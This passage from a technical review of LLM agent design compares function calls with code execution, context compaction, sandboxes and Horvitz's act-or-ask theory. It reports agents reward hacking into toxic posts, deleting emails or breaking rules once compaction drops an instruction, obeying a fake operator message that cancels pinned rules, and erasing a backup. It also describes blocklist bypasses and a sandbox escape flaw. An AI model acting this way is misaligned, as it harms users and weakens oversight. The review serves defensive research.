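In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues tested whether self-review can replace outside feedback. They asked models to review and revise their answers to reasoning problems without any outside information. The models didn't reliably improve, and their accuracy sometimes fell because they also changed correct answers to wrong ones. Some earlier studies had reported better results, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, and a user with a new problem doesn't have those answers.

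That finding is now partly out of date. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, and these models often find and fix their mistakes along the way. But a model that is better at correcting calculations isn't necessarily better at detecting that it has exceeded its instructions, because it may misread a request the same way when it checks its work.

A second agent can review the work instead. Srinivasan and colleagues required a reviewer in their teams to approve each coder's part before it counted as finished. They tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed everything. None reliably made the teams as safe as a single agent, even when the reviewers had instructions to test the whole system for safety problems.

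The reviewers more likely failed for lack of authority than for lack of ability, since the safety lead ran on the same model. The lead was in charge of the whole system and could fix any file, while a reviewer could only approve one coder's work or send it back. Adding a critic to a team may achieve little unless the critic has the authority to act on what it finds.

### Side effects of a feedback loop

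Even accurate feedback can cause unwanted behavior in an agent if it covers only part of what the user wants. In one experiment in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024), a model wrote social media posts and revised them to attract more engagement. Engagement rose over successive rounds, but so did the toxicity of the posts. Nobody had asked for toxic posts, but they attracted engagement, and the feedback measured only engagement.

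The model adapts during such a loop because the conversation contains its earlier attempts and their results, while its weights stay the same. A test of a single reply could therefore miss the problem. Persistence instructions are a reason for caution because they add rounds, which give the model more opportunities to find a harmful way to improve the score.

Coding agents face a similar problem with error messages. If a script fails because a folder is read-only, the restriction might be a bug or a barrier that someone put there on purpose, and the "permission denied" message may look much the same in both cases. A prompt to fix errors and try another approach doesn't help the model tell them apart.

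### Inferring progress from the conversation

A conventional program for tidying a folder would need code to record which files it had checked and which deletions the owner had approved. With implicit state inference, the programmer doesn't have to write this code, because the model infers the same information from the conversation.

*Slipstream* (2026), a paper on managing long conversations, describes the conversation as the agent's working state. It contains what the agent has observed and finished, which goals remain and which constraints apply, all mixed together as ordinary text. A conventional program can look up whether the owner approved a deletion, but a model has to find the relevant remark and interpret it correctly at every new step.

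Models can struggle to use conversation history even when all of it is available. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took tasks that models could do from one complete instruction and revealed the same information over several turns. Performance dropped by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. The models often made assumptions early, attempted a full solution too soon and then relied too heavily on it. The users were simulated, and the models are now more than a year old, but real users often explain what they want a bit at a time. An agent that acts on an early assumption can delete a file before the user has finished explaining.

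### Rules that compaction removes

Context compaction makes the record less complete. *Slipstream* describes it as the dominant approach for agents on long tasks, and says many systems compact well before the conversation reaches the model's limit because models tend to do worse with very long inputs. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of compaction in a coding agent, collected users' complaints that, after compaction, agents redid finished work, returned to rejected ideas, stopped following standing instructions and acted on plans still awaiting approval. Such complaints can't show how common these failures are, but two experiments from 2026 measured some of them.

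In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied side constraints, their term for instructions about how to do a task, such as "show me the draft before sending anything". If one disappears, the main goal still makes sense, so the agent can carry on with no sign that anything is missing.

After a reported case of an agent deleting emails, researchers asked an agent to suggest messages to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". When the conversation exceeded 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), the harness compacted it. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorize any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

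Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions without it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 sessions with it (8%).

The comparison before and after compaction has a weakness, because the message to continue came only afterwards and may have encouraged the agent to act. In a fairer comparison, the researchers kept the summary and the mailbox the same but had the user repeat the instruction along with the message to continue. Sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction did matter, but repeating it wasn't enough to make the agent safe.

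Wang and colleagues then tested 15 constraints in several kinds of long conversations, and the summaries kept an average of only 17% of them. The researchers had made some of these conversations by joining many unrelated chats, so a summarizer might reasonably drop a remark from an old chat. But losses were also high for 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software projects, where no method kept more than 28.6%. Retention was much higher in shorter conversations, reaching about 90% in one setting when the researchers compacted 10,000 tokens instead of 100,000.

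Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave models the same request with and without compaction. Each test began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After a stretch of unrelated work, the user asked for something that broke the rule. Chen ran nine of these tasks on seven models. No model broke the rule while the full conversation was visible, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. Models that were never given the rule did what it would have forbidden in 47% of runs, so compaction removed roughly two-thirds of the rule's effect.

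A further test on one model, GLM-5.1, separated the effect of losing the rule from the effect of conversation length. The model never broke the rule when it read the full conversation. It broke it in 60% of runs when it read a summary that omitted the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

The results depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. On the five tasks with company rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the difference is large. A developer could carefully test the model that carries out the tasks and still get an unsafe agent by using a different model to write the summaries.

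After compaction, violations rose most for rules specific to one organization, such as a $100 spending limit, where they increased by 50 points. They rose by only 6 points for actions that models already tend to refuse because of their training, such as revealing someone's social security number. An agent that passes a standard safety test after compaction may therefore still fail to follow its own user's instructions.

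Compaction had no effect on rules in the system message, because the harness preserved that message. When the same rules came from the user during the conversation, violations rose by 50 points. Developers' rules are therefore better protected than rules users add during a conversation.

Chen deliberately kept the summaries short and instructed the agents to end with a single tool call, which discouraged them from asking a question instead. So real agents may break rules less often. But many long jobs involve several compactions, and in Chen's tests violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

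AutoGen has a setting that keeps only the most recent messages and drops older ones without summarizing them. Chen tested it in 20 runs with DeepSeek-V4. In every run, a rule the agent was supposed to follow disappeared from the message history, and the agent broke it.

### Keeping rules and records elsewhere

One remedy, which Chen calls "constraint pinning", is to store rules separately and add them back after each compaction. It reduced violations to zero in all seven models, and the pinned rule took up about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents overly cautious, since they completed 99% of the permitted actions in a separate test.

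Pinning works only if something first recognizes the rule. Wang and colleagues used a model to identify constraints as users stated them and append them to the summary. This kept over 90% of the constraints in their three main settings, compared with 17% for ordinary summaries. The rest were still lost, and a user wouldn't necessarily know which ones. Constraints that users imply without stating are even harder to recognize, and Chen's method isn't meant to cover them.

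A stored rule can also become outdated. If a user writes "don't delete anything yet" and later approves the deletions, the stored rule has to change too. Failing to record that a user has withdrawn a permission is more dangerous, because the agent might keep acting on it. Chen found that violations rose from 0% to 17% when a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and canceled the pinned rules. Adding a note that conversation messages couldn't override the rules reduced violations only to 10%.

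Facts about progress need to be stored differently, because there are too many to repeat after every compaction. *You don't need long context* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that has to remember a series of coin tosses. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of n tosses, so no summary of fixed size can distinguish them all once n is large enough. The harness can instead save the full history in a file, and the agent can look up the 500th toss when it needs it.

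Searching stored history works for questions the agent knows it has to answer, such as whether it has already checked a file, but it works less well for prohibitions. An agent that has lost all trace of "don't act until I tell you to" has no particular reason to search for that instruction before deleting an email. So a harness can leave most of the history in storage, but it should include the user's prohibitions in every prompt.

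Even then, the model has to obey them, which it didn't always do in Wang and colleagues' inbox test. An approval prompt on the delete function would stop the agent even when the model disobeyed, but only if someone had turned the user's remark into a setting.

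## Tests of agents that run code and call functions

Whether a setting can stop an unwanted action depends partly on how the model requests it. A function call names one action from a list the developer wrote in advance, while a program can combine many actions that nobody listed. Suppose a user asks an agent to move every file older than a year from the "reports" folder to the "archive" folder.

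### One task done both ways

With function calls, the work starts before the user types anything. The developer writes two functions, list_files and archive_file, and describes each one's purpose and arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, uses a JSON schema for this, a standard way of stating which fields a piece of data must have and of what type. The harness sends the descriptions to the model with the user's request. Then:

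1. The model replies with the name list_files and the argument "reports".
2. The harness checks that the function exists and that the argument has the right form, and runs the function.
3. The harness adds the result, a list of names and dates, to the conversation and queries the model again.
4. The model compares the dates with today's and requests archive_file for each old file, either one at a time or several in one reply.
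5. The harness runs those requests too, and the model tells the user what it moved.

OpenAI also has a strict mode that makes the model's arguments match the schema. This prevents errors such as a missing folder name, but a call that matches the schema can still name "budget.xlsx" when the user wanted to move a different file.

With code execution, the developer only has to provide a place to run programs. The model might write this one in Python:

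```python
import shutil, time
from pathlib import Path

one_year_ago = time.time() - 365 * 24 * 60 * 60
for file in list(Path("reports").iterdir()):
    if file.is_file() and file.stat().st_mtime < one_year_ago:
        shutil.move(file, Path("archive") / file.name)
        print("Archived", file.name)
```

The program goes through the folder, checks when each file last changed, and moves the old ones. The harness runs the program and returns the names it prints. If the archive folder doesn't exist yet, the program stops and the harness returns the error message instead. The model can then write a new version that creates the folder first.

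If the archive already contains a file with the same name, the program also replaces it without an error message. A developer can guard against this once in archive_file and protect every later call, whereas a model that writes a new program each time has to include a check in each one.

### What each approach allows

An agent that can call only list_files and archive_file can't email a file, however it combines them. The developer knows all its possible actions before it starts. But how much a set of functions restricts an agent depends on what each function allows. If archive_file accepts any location on the computer, the agent could archive files that the operating system needs. Codex's "shell" function runs whatever command the model writes, so it restricts the agent very little.

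A short list of functions limits the agent to what the developer thought of. If the user also wants the old files compressed, an agent with these two functions has to refuse. An agent with a general interpreter could compress them, and could also do anything else its environment allows.

Function calls are easier to check than programs. Almost anyone can understand a request to archive "budget.xlsx", and a few lines of code can reject any file outside "reports". Reading a program takes some skill, and even a programmer might miss the overwriting problem. But the program shows the whole plan at once, while 40 separate requests reveal it one file at a time.

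Software that looks for dangerous commands in a program is unreliable, because the same action can take many forms. A rule against the usual delete command, for example, doesn't stop a Python program from deleting a file with Python's own function. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the kind of bypass.

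Varda and Pai's *Code Mode* (2025), from the internet company Cloudflare, describes a middle way in which a list of tools becomes a set of functions that a model can use inside a program. The program can loop through hundreds of files, but it runs in an isolated environment and can affect the outside world only through the functions it receives. The developer keeps a fixed list of possible actions, which the model can combine freely.

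### From CodeAct to current models

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made an influential early case for agents that act by running code. It compared this approach, called CodeAct, with JSON requests and plain text commands on 17 models.

On tasks that needed a single call, GPT-4 scored 82.7% with JSON and 76.7% with code. The researchers then wrote 82 harder tasks that typically required several tools, in areas such as finance and travel planning. GPT-4 solved 74.4% of these with code, 52.4% with JSON and 53.7% with text, and code took about two fewer turns. Since GPT-4 was less accurate with code on single calls, code probably helped on the harder tasks because a program can repeat steps and reuse results. However, the 10-turn limit disadvantaged the formats that needed a separate turn for each call. The open models of the time solved at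 most 15.9% of the harder tasks in any format.

Those models are now obsolete, but *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with 14 newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using 309 function-calling tasks. Eleven of the models did at least as well with code as with JSON, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol improved from 72.2% to 82.8%. But the average over all 14 models was slightly lower with code, at 77.0% compared with 78.6% with JSON.

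The average fell because of three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, which lost 20 to 27 points. They often wrote the two characters "\n" where a program needs an actual line break, so any program longer than one line failed. The other 11 models averaged 82.3% with code and 78.0% with JSON. A developer choosing between the two should therefore test the specific model, since one formatting error can outweigh the general advantages of code.

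Code was also better for very long lists of actions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 could correctly make up to 70 function calls at once. It succeeded on 75% of tasks with 72 calls and on none with 100, while a program handled all 100 calls. GPT-5.6-Sol did not have this problem with function calls, but some agents might leave part of a folder of 100 old files untouched.

The main weakness of this study is that each function only returned the arguments it had received, so Patel and colleagues tested whether models could write the right calls, not whether they could use the results. In one task, the model had to find the circumference of a circle with radius 7 and use it as the side of a square. The program called the circumference function but ignored its output and calculated 2π × 7 itself. This works for geometry, but an agent needs a function's output when it can't calculate the answer, such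 as the date on a file it has never seen.

### Programs that have to predict results

With function calls, the model reads each result before it writes the next request. When the model writes a program that uses several functions, the program has to handle results the model hasn't seen yet. If the program compares dates as numbers but list_files returns them as text such as "2025-03-01", the comparison fails.

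In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026), an independent researcher, measured how much it matters to tell a model what each function returns. Rai built a simulated company with 42 tools for jobs such as billing, calendars and support, and gave three open-weight models 119 tasks. The tools changed the company's records, and a program checked the final records instead of relying on the model's account. In one version of code execution, each function came with a short description of what it returned. In another, the model had only the return type, a list or a dictionary, which are two basic ways of storing data in Python.

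| Model | Function calls | Code with result descriptions | Code without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Without the descriptions, code was much worse than function calls for two of the three models. With them, code was clearly better for Qwen and Nemotron, while Gemma's small gain could be due to chance. Comparisons that favor function calls may therefore partly reflect poor documentation. However, Rai wrote the descriptions by hand, and the tasks came from only 21 templates. The models were fairly small and ran with their reasoning turned off, so larger models might guess the form of a result more reliably.

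Function calls have an advantage when the next step depends on judgment. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared function calls with code, using three OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Function calls often took dozens of turns, while code usually took one, and the results were mostly similar in quality. But on some tasks that combined tools from three sources, code did worse because the program left out a condition the task needed. An agent making one call at a time could sometimes notice such a problem and recover. Felendler and colleagues also point out that when an agent works in steps, a person can step in between failed attempts.

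In the archive task, an agent working in steps might see a file named "lease_signed_do_not_move.pdf" in the list and ask about it. The Python program would move the file before the model saw its name in the output. To check the names first, the model could write one program to list the old files and a second to move them, but this would take an extra turn.

### The cost of reading everything

Much of the recent interest in code comes from its lower cost. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (2025) explains how costs grow for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the company launched in November 2024. Any agent that supports MCP can connect to any service made available through it, so some agents now have hundreds or thousands of tools. The harness usually puts all the tools' descriptions in the prompt. The model also has to read every result, even one it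 only passes on. Copying the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one service to another could add 50,000 tokens.

In Anthropic's example, letting the model look up only the tools it needs and use them in a program cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000. The example illustrates a favorable case, not a measured average.

Earlier results also accumulate. *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of a task with N calls made one after another. Before the first call there are no earlier results to read, before the second there is one, and so on. If each result is r tokens long, the total amount of rereading is:

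r × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = r × N(N − 1) / 2

For 40 calls with results of 200 tokens each, that comes to 156,000 tokens, although the results contain only 8,000. The actual cost is often lower, because a model can make several calls in one reply and providers may charge less for text they have recently processed.

In Rai's test, code used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than function calls, partly because the model could search for tools instead of reading all 42 descriptions. Function calls took about 148,000 tokens per task with 200 tools, and with 2,000 the descriptions no longer fit in the model's context window. *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents in realistic product settings, also tested the effect of letting models run code. On tasks where models always chose to use code, they made far fewer tool calls and often scored higher, while costs and scores hardly changed on tasks where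 they never used it.

The savings are smaller for coding agents, which can already run commands. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex either their normal tools, mainly a command line, or a single tool for running code. Success rates differed by less than three percentage points. On computation tasks, the single tool cut Claude Code's costs by 24.6% compared with the cheapest alternative. Codex's saving on these tasks was small and could be due to chance. On changes to existing software, the single tool cut Codex's costs by 19.9%. It seemed to raise Claude Code's costs, partly because the agent had to write a program for every edit, but that increase could also be due to chance.

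Running code often uses fewer resources than calling functions and is sometimes more accurate, but the best choice depends on the model and the task. Rai, and separately Felendler and colleagues, also tested whether an attacker could cause unauthorized actions, but neither reported how often agents do more than the user asked when nobody is attacking them.

### AutoGen's mathematics and safeguard tests

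AutoGen scored 69.48% in mathematics, compared with 55.18% for GPT-4 alone, an early example of what a model can gain from running code. GPT-4 alone had to calculate in text, while AutoGen's assistant could write Python, use an algebra library that the researchers had installed, and try again after an error.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the code and how much from the extra attempts or the long system prompt. AutoGen also did better than ChatGPT with its code tool on 120 of the hardest problems, so access to Python probably wasn't the only cause. A program can also run without errors and still give a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues report that AutoGen's code produced an incorrect answer in one of three trials on a number theory problem.

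In another application, AutoGen answered questions about a supply chain, such as what would happen if a coffee supplier stopped shipping to one roastery. A Writer agent wrote a program to calculate the answer and sent it to a Commander agent. The Commander passed it to a Safeguard agent, which checked whether the program was malicious or could leak information. The Commander ran the program if the Safeguard approved it and otherwise sent it back to the Writer.

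Wu and colleagues compared this arrangement with a single agent that both wrote and checked the code. They used 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe, and measured the F1 score for identifying unsafe code. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged programs that really are unsafe, with recall (R), the share of unsafe programs that the agent flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The separate Safeguard agent raised F1 by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo. This suggests a second agent with a narrow job can help, especially when the model is weak. It's unclear how well the result would carry over to ordinary use, where unsafe programs are much rarer than in the test, which had one in two.

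Suppose a checker catches 95% of unsafe programs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, its precision, recall and F1 are all 95%. Now suppose only 100 of 10,000 programs are unsafe. The checker catches 95 of them but also flags 495 safe programs, so its precision falls to 16% and its F1 to about 28%. A person reviewing the flagged programs would find most of them harmless. The checker would also still miss five unsafe programs, and F1 counts a missed unsafe program much like a false alarm, although the missed program could do far more harm.

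The supply-chain system also saved time. In a test with 10 questions, one expert programmer needed about a minute and a half per question, compared with more than four and a half minutes using ChatGPT's code tool. Both systems answered eight questions correctly. With ChatGPT, the user had to read the instructions, copy the code and run it by hand. Automating those steps made the work faster but removed a chance for a person to check the code before it ran. AutoGen's version relied on the Safeguard instead.

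### The chess test

AutoGen's chess application most clearly shows the difference between an instruction and a programmed check. The players can be people or models, and they write their moves in ordinary language, often with jokes. A board agent uses a model to translate each message into standard chess notation, and ordinary code then tries the move on a virtual board. If the move is illegal, the board agent returns an error, and the player must try again before the game can continue.

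Wu and colleagues removed the board agent and added a sentence to both players' prompts: "You should make sure both you and the opponent are making legal moves." The players then made illegal moves that disrupted the game. Wu and colleagues give no count of how often this happened, and the models are long out of date, so the demonstration can't show how reliably a current model would follow the sentence.

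The instruction makes illegal moves less likely, but the game still accepts whatever the player writes. The board agent stops illegal moves from taking effect. The board also stores the position of every piece, so the players don't have to work it out from the conversation, and an error message identifies the move to reconsider.

Even the board agent relies partly on a model, which translates the messages. If the model misread a move as a different legal one, the code would accept it. The code also allows terrible moves, as long as they are legal. Chess is unusually easy to check because its rules are exact. A programmer can write a check for "files older than a year", but not for "files I no longer need" unless the user first explains what that means.

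Models now follow some instructions very reliably. Yang and colleagues couldn't turn off a file-editing tool in Codex, so they told the agent in the prompt not to use it, and direct uses of the tool stayed below 1%. Codex could obey and still finish its work because it had another way to edit files. In Lee and colleagues' office tasks, where obeying a rule meant leaving the task unfinished, agents broke the rule in 32.2% of runs even without added pressure. A failure rate just under 1% was acceptable for Yang and colleagues' cost comparison, but it would be too high for an instruction not to delete a live database.

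### Sandboxes and their costs

If a sandbox lets the archive program write only to "reports" and "archive", a mistake in the program can't damage the rest of the computer. The sandbox also limits the damage if the model follows hostile instructions in text returned by a tool, such as a web page or an email.

Anthropic warns that running code safely requires an isolated environment, limits on computing resources and monitoring, which add work that direct function calls avoid. Isolation may slow the agent only a little. One system that Rashidi reviews added less than 30% to the running time of most requests. The bigger drawback is usually that the agent can do less, such as when it can't download a library it needs because it has no network access.

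That creates pressure to loosen the limits. Rashidi describes a project whose designers reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. They found that users often had to choose between giving the agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions. A moderately strict sandbox that lets the agent work quickly may be safer in practice than a very strict one that users soon turn off.

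Sandboxes are software, so they can also fail. Rashidi confirmed that a program many containers depend on had a flaw, since patched, that let code escape to the host computer. Two other flaws could affect Claude Code before a user had decided whether to trust a project.

### Narrow credentials

Many agents work with online services, where a sandbox on the user's computer offers less protection. An agent with a password that allows it to delete a company's records can do so with a single request over the network.

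One precaution is to keep credentials away from the model so that it can't copy them into a file or a message. In Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns*, the model's program runs in isolation and receives a function for making requests, while the surrounding software adds the credential. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* describes a similar arrangement in which the platform stores a user's credentials and adds them to each connection.

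However, hiding a credential doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. If the request function accepts deletions, the program can still delete data. The developer also has to choose a credential with few permissions, such as one that can read invoices but not change them. One system in Rashidi's survey issues a temporary permission for each part of a task and withdraws it as soon as that part is done. If the permission weren't withdrawn, an agent that needed to delete one test record might still be able to delete real records later.

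Someone has to decide which permissions each task needs, and a wrong guess either stops the work or leaves the agent with too much access. In Rai's study, a model chose the tools for each task quite accurately, selecting fewer than three on average, but Rai warns against treating its choice as an authorization decision.

### Undoing mistakes

Sandboxes and credentials limit where an agent can act, but the agent can still make mistakes within those limits. Making its operations reversible reduces the damage. A developer can replace deletion with a move to a trash folder, save a snapshot before the agent starts, or hold its changes in a separate layer until a person accepts them.

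Yang and colleagues used such a layer in their experiments. They turned off the agents' approval prompts and sandboxes, but each agent's changes went into a temporary layer above the original files. Deleting that layer restored the files for the next run. This suited an experiment because nobody needed to keep the agents' work. An ordinary user would have to decide which changes to keep, and might accept a harmful one by mistake.

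According to Rashidi, one system saves and restores snapshots of an agent's state in a few milliseconds by recording only what changed. Another groups actions into units that either finish completely or have no effect, and its designers report that every rollback in their tests succeeded. Neither method can unsend an email or take back a payment, so those actions still need a credential with limited permissions or a person's approval beforehand.

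Many programmers already use a version control system such as Git, which records successive versions of a project, so a person can compare an agent's edits with the previous version and reverse them. Git protects only the files that someone has added to it. Programmers usually keep credentials out of it for security, so it probably wouldn't have saved the old credentials file in Qu and colleagues' folder test.

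The project's Git history also needs protection from the agent. Yang and colleagues used a script to erase it before each run so that the agents couldn't look up the correct answer. An agent with full access to the folder could do the same. A copy on another machine is safer, provided that the agent's credentials don't work there. In the database deletion that Qu and colleagues cite, the agent erased the backup too.

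For the archive task, a developer could limit the program to writing in two folders, take a snapshot of both, and provide a move function that does not overwrite existing files. The agent might still archive a report that the user needed that afternoon, but the user could move it back.

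## Theory of when an agent should act, ask or wait

An agent that asks before archiving each old report saves the user little or no work, but one that never asks will sometimes archive a report the user still needs. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz worked out how a program could choose between asking and acting. Wu and colleagues cite that paper in their advice on human involvement.

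In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can start an action. Horvitz's example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. The estimate came from a statistical model trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

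### Expected utility and thresholds

Horvitz gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it is for the user. The expected utility of an action is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

EU(act) = p × (utility if wanted) + (1 − p) × (utility if unwanted)

The same formula applies to asking and to doing nothing, and the program should pick the option with the highest result. Horvitz first compares acting with doing nothing. If doing nothing is worth zero, a wanted action gains B and an unwanted one loses L, the two options are equal when pB = (1 − p)L. Solving for p gives the threshold:

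p* = L / (L + B)

The program should act when the probability that the user wants the action is above the threshold p*. A bigger possible loss raises the threshold, and a bigger gain lowers it. The program can also ask first. Asking is usually a little worse than acting when the user wants the action, because the question takes time, but much better when the user doesn't. Including this option replaces the single threshold with two. Doing nothing is best below the lower one, asking is best between them, and acting is best above the upper one.

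### A worked example

Suppose an agent tidying a folder finds an old file. It can delete the file permanently, ask the owner, or leave it alone. These payoffs are only illustrative:

| | Owner wants it deleted | Owner wants to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −200 |
| Ask | 8 | −2 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 |

The expected utilities are:

EU(delete) = 10p − 200(1 − p) = 210p − 200

EU(ask) = 8p − 2(1 − p) = 10p − 2

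EU(leave) = 0

Asking is better than leaving the file when 10p − 2 > 0, which means p > 0.20. Deleting is better than asking when 210p − 200 > 10p − 2, which means p > 0.99. The agent should therefore ask when p is between 0.20 and 0.99.

At p = 0.9, the agent is fairly sure the owner wants the file gone, but deleting it has an expected utility of −11, compared with 7 for asking. A rule against asking therefore lowers the best available expected utility from 7 to zero, which the agent gets by leaving the file. Deleting is better than leaving only when p is above 200/210, or about 0.95. But if the prompt also contains a persistence instruction, the agent may delete the file anyway.

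Suppose the agent moves the file to a trash folder instead, and having to restore a file the owner wanted to keep lowers utility by only 4. The expected utility of acting becomes 14p − 4, which exceeds that of asking when p is above 0.50. The agent can reasonably act on a much weaker guess about what the owner wants, even though it is no better at guessing.

So far the owner has read every question. If the owner approves half of the unwanted deletions without noticing, half of the questions about files they want to keep end in a loss of 200 instead of 2. The average is −101, and the expected utility of asking becomes:

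EU(ask) = 8p − 101(1 − p) = 109p − 101

| Situation | Leave it | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion, attentive owner | below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Move to trash, attentive owner | below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.50 | above 0.50 |
| Permanent deletion, owner misses half | below 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.98 | above 0.98 |

In the last row, acting becomes the best choice slightly earlier because asking is less useful, not because deletion is any safer. An agent that wrongly assumes the owner is paying attention is a more serious problem. At p = 0.5 it would ask, expecting a utility of 3, but the true figure is −46.5, which is far worse than leaving the file alone.

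*The Oversight Game* (2025) models the person's choice to pay attention as well as the agent's choice to ask. At each step the agent either "plays" or "asks", and the person either "trusts" or "oversees". The person's review starts only if the agent asks and the person oversees. If the agent plays, the person can't override it, so safety depends on the agent choosing to ask. If the harness enforces an approval prompt, safety no longer depends on that choice, but only for the actions the prompt covers.

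### Waiting, and doing less

Waiting can also mean acting later. Horvitz found that people took longer to accept help with scheduling when the email was longer, presumably because they were still reading it. LookOut therefore delayed its offer according to the length of the message. An interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so whether a question is worth asking depends partly on when the agent asks it.

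LookOut could also do only part of a job. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, an agent unsure whether to delete a file could list it for deletion without deleting it.

When the user didn't answer a question, Horvitz's LookOut did nothing. AutoGen instead runs the code if the reply is empty. LookOut's default seems better for anything hard to undo, because a user who skips a question may just be busy.

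### Estimating the probabilities and payoffs

LookOut estimated the probability of one goal from one kind of text, and a wrong guess usually meant an unwanted calendar window. An LLM-based agent may have to judge thousands of different actions from a conversation. One missing fact can also make it misjudge both the probability and the payoffs. If the agent doesn't know that a credentials file is the only copy, it will overestimate how likely the owner is to want it deleted and underestimate the damage.

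In the example, small errors in p matter a lot near the upper threshold. An agent that estimates p at 0.995 will delete the file. If the true value is 0.95, deleting has an expected utility of −0.5, compared with 7.5 for asking.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models respond to the considerations in this kind of calculation. Ten models judged proposed actions in 156 short scenarios, choosing whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Many scenarios came in pairs meant to differ in one respect, such as whether a file went to the trash or was permanently deleted. Making an action irreversible reduced how often models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. The models generally responded in the right direction, but by very different amounts. The exact sizes are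 uncertain because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

Every model asked less often when it carried out a task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the tasks. The cause isn't clear because the two settings differed in several ways. For example, the tasks never mentioned permission. Still, a developer can't assume that an agent will ask as often during a task as the model does when judging proposed actions.

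People don't agree on the right answer either. Three computer science students labeled the 156 scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79. When the user hadn't asked for an action, the models rarely chose it, but at least two of the three students approved it in 8 of 12 cases.

The answer to even a good question may not resolve an agent's doubt, although the payoff of 8 for asking assumes that it does. When Pochampally answered the agents' questions with a plain "yes", the agent went ahead after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only a third of questions about timing.

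The models did much better with written rules. Three of them chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time. On one set of written policies, those three made six errors, all of them unnecessary questions. This supports a simpler use of Horvitz's theory, in which people make the estimates. LookOut let users set the two thresholds directly, and a developer can likewise decide in advance that permanent deletion always needs approval.

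### Many small risks

Suppose the agent is correctly 99.5% sure about each of 100 files. For each file, deleting has an expected utility of 8.95 and asking has 7.95, so the model recommends deleting all of them. But if the errors are independent, the chance of deleting at least one file the owner wanted is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The recommendation to delete still has the higher expected total, 895 compared with 795 for asking about each file separately. But the calculation assumes that losses add up, and a single wrong deletion could ruin all the later work. Errors can also share a cause. If the agent misunderstood the request, it may be wrong about most of the files.

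Asking the owner once about the whole list is better. If reading the list counts as a loss of 20 for the owner, ten times the loss from a single unwanted question, and the owner catches every mistake, the expected total is 995 − 20 = 975.

Longer tasks raise the separate problem of where to put such questions. An early mistake can spoil every later step if the person checks the work only at the end, but checking every step is tedious. *When Should Users Check?* (Weitekamp and MacLellan, 2025) models the time people spend confirming a step, diagnosing an error, correcting it and redoing the work, and places checks where they should save the most time. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. However, the model minimizes time, so it would need an additional penalty for irreversible harm.

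*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human checks to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. In the deletion example, it would take roughly 300 correct decisions in a row to be reasonably confident that p is above 0.99, because an agent that is wrong 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 299 attempts. The record of decisions also has to show what the owner really wanted. If the owner approves half of the unwanted deletions without noticing, a list of approvals will make the agent look better than it is.

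### Levels of autonomy

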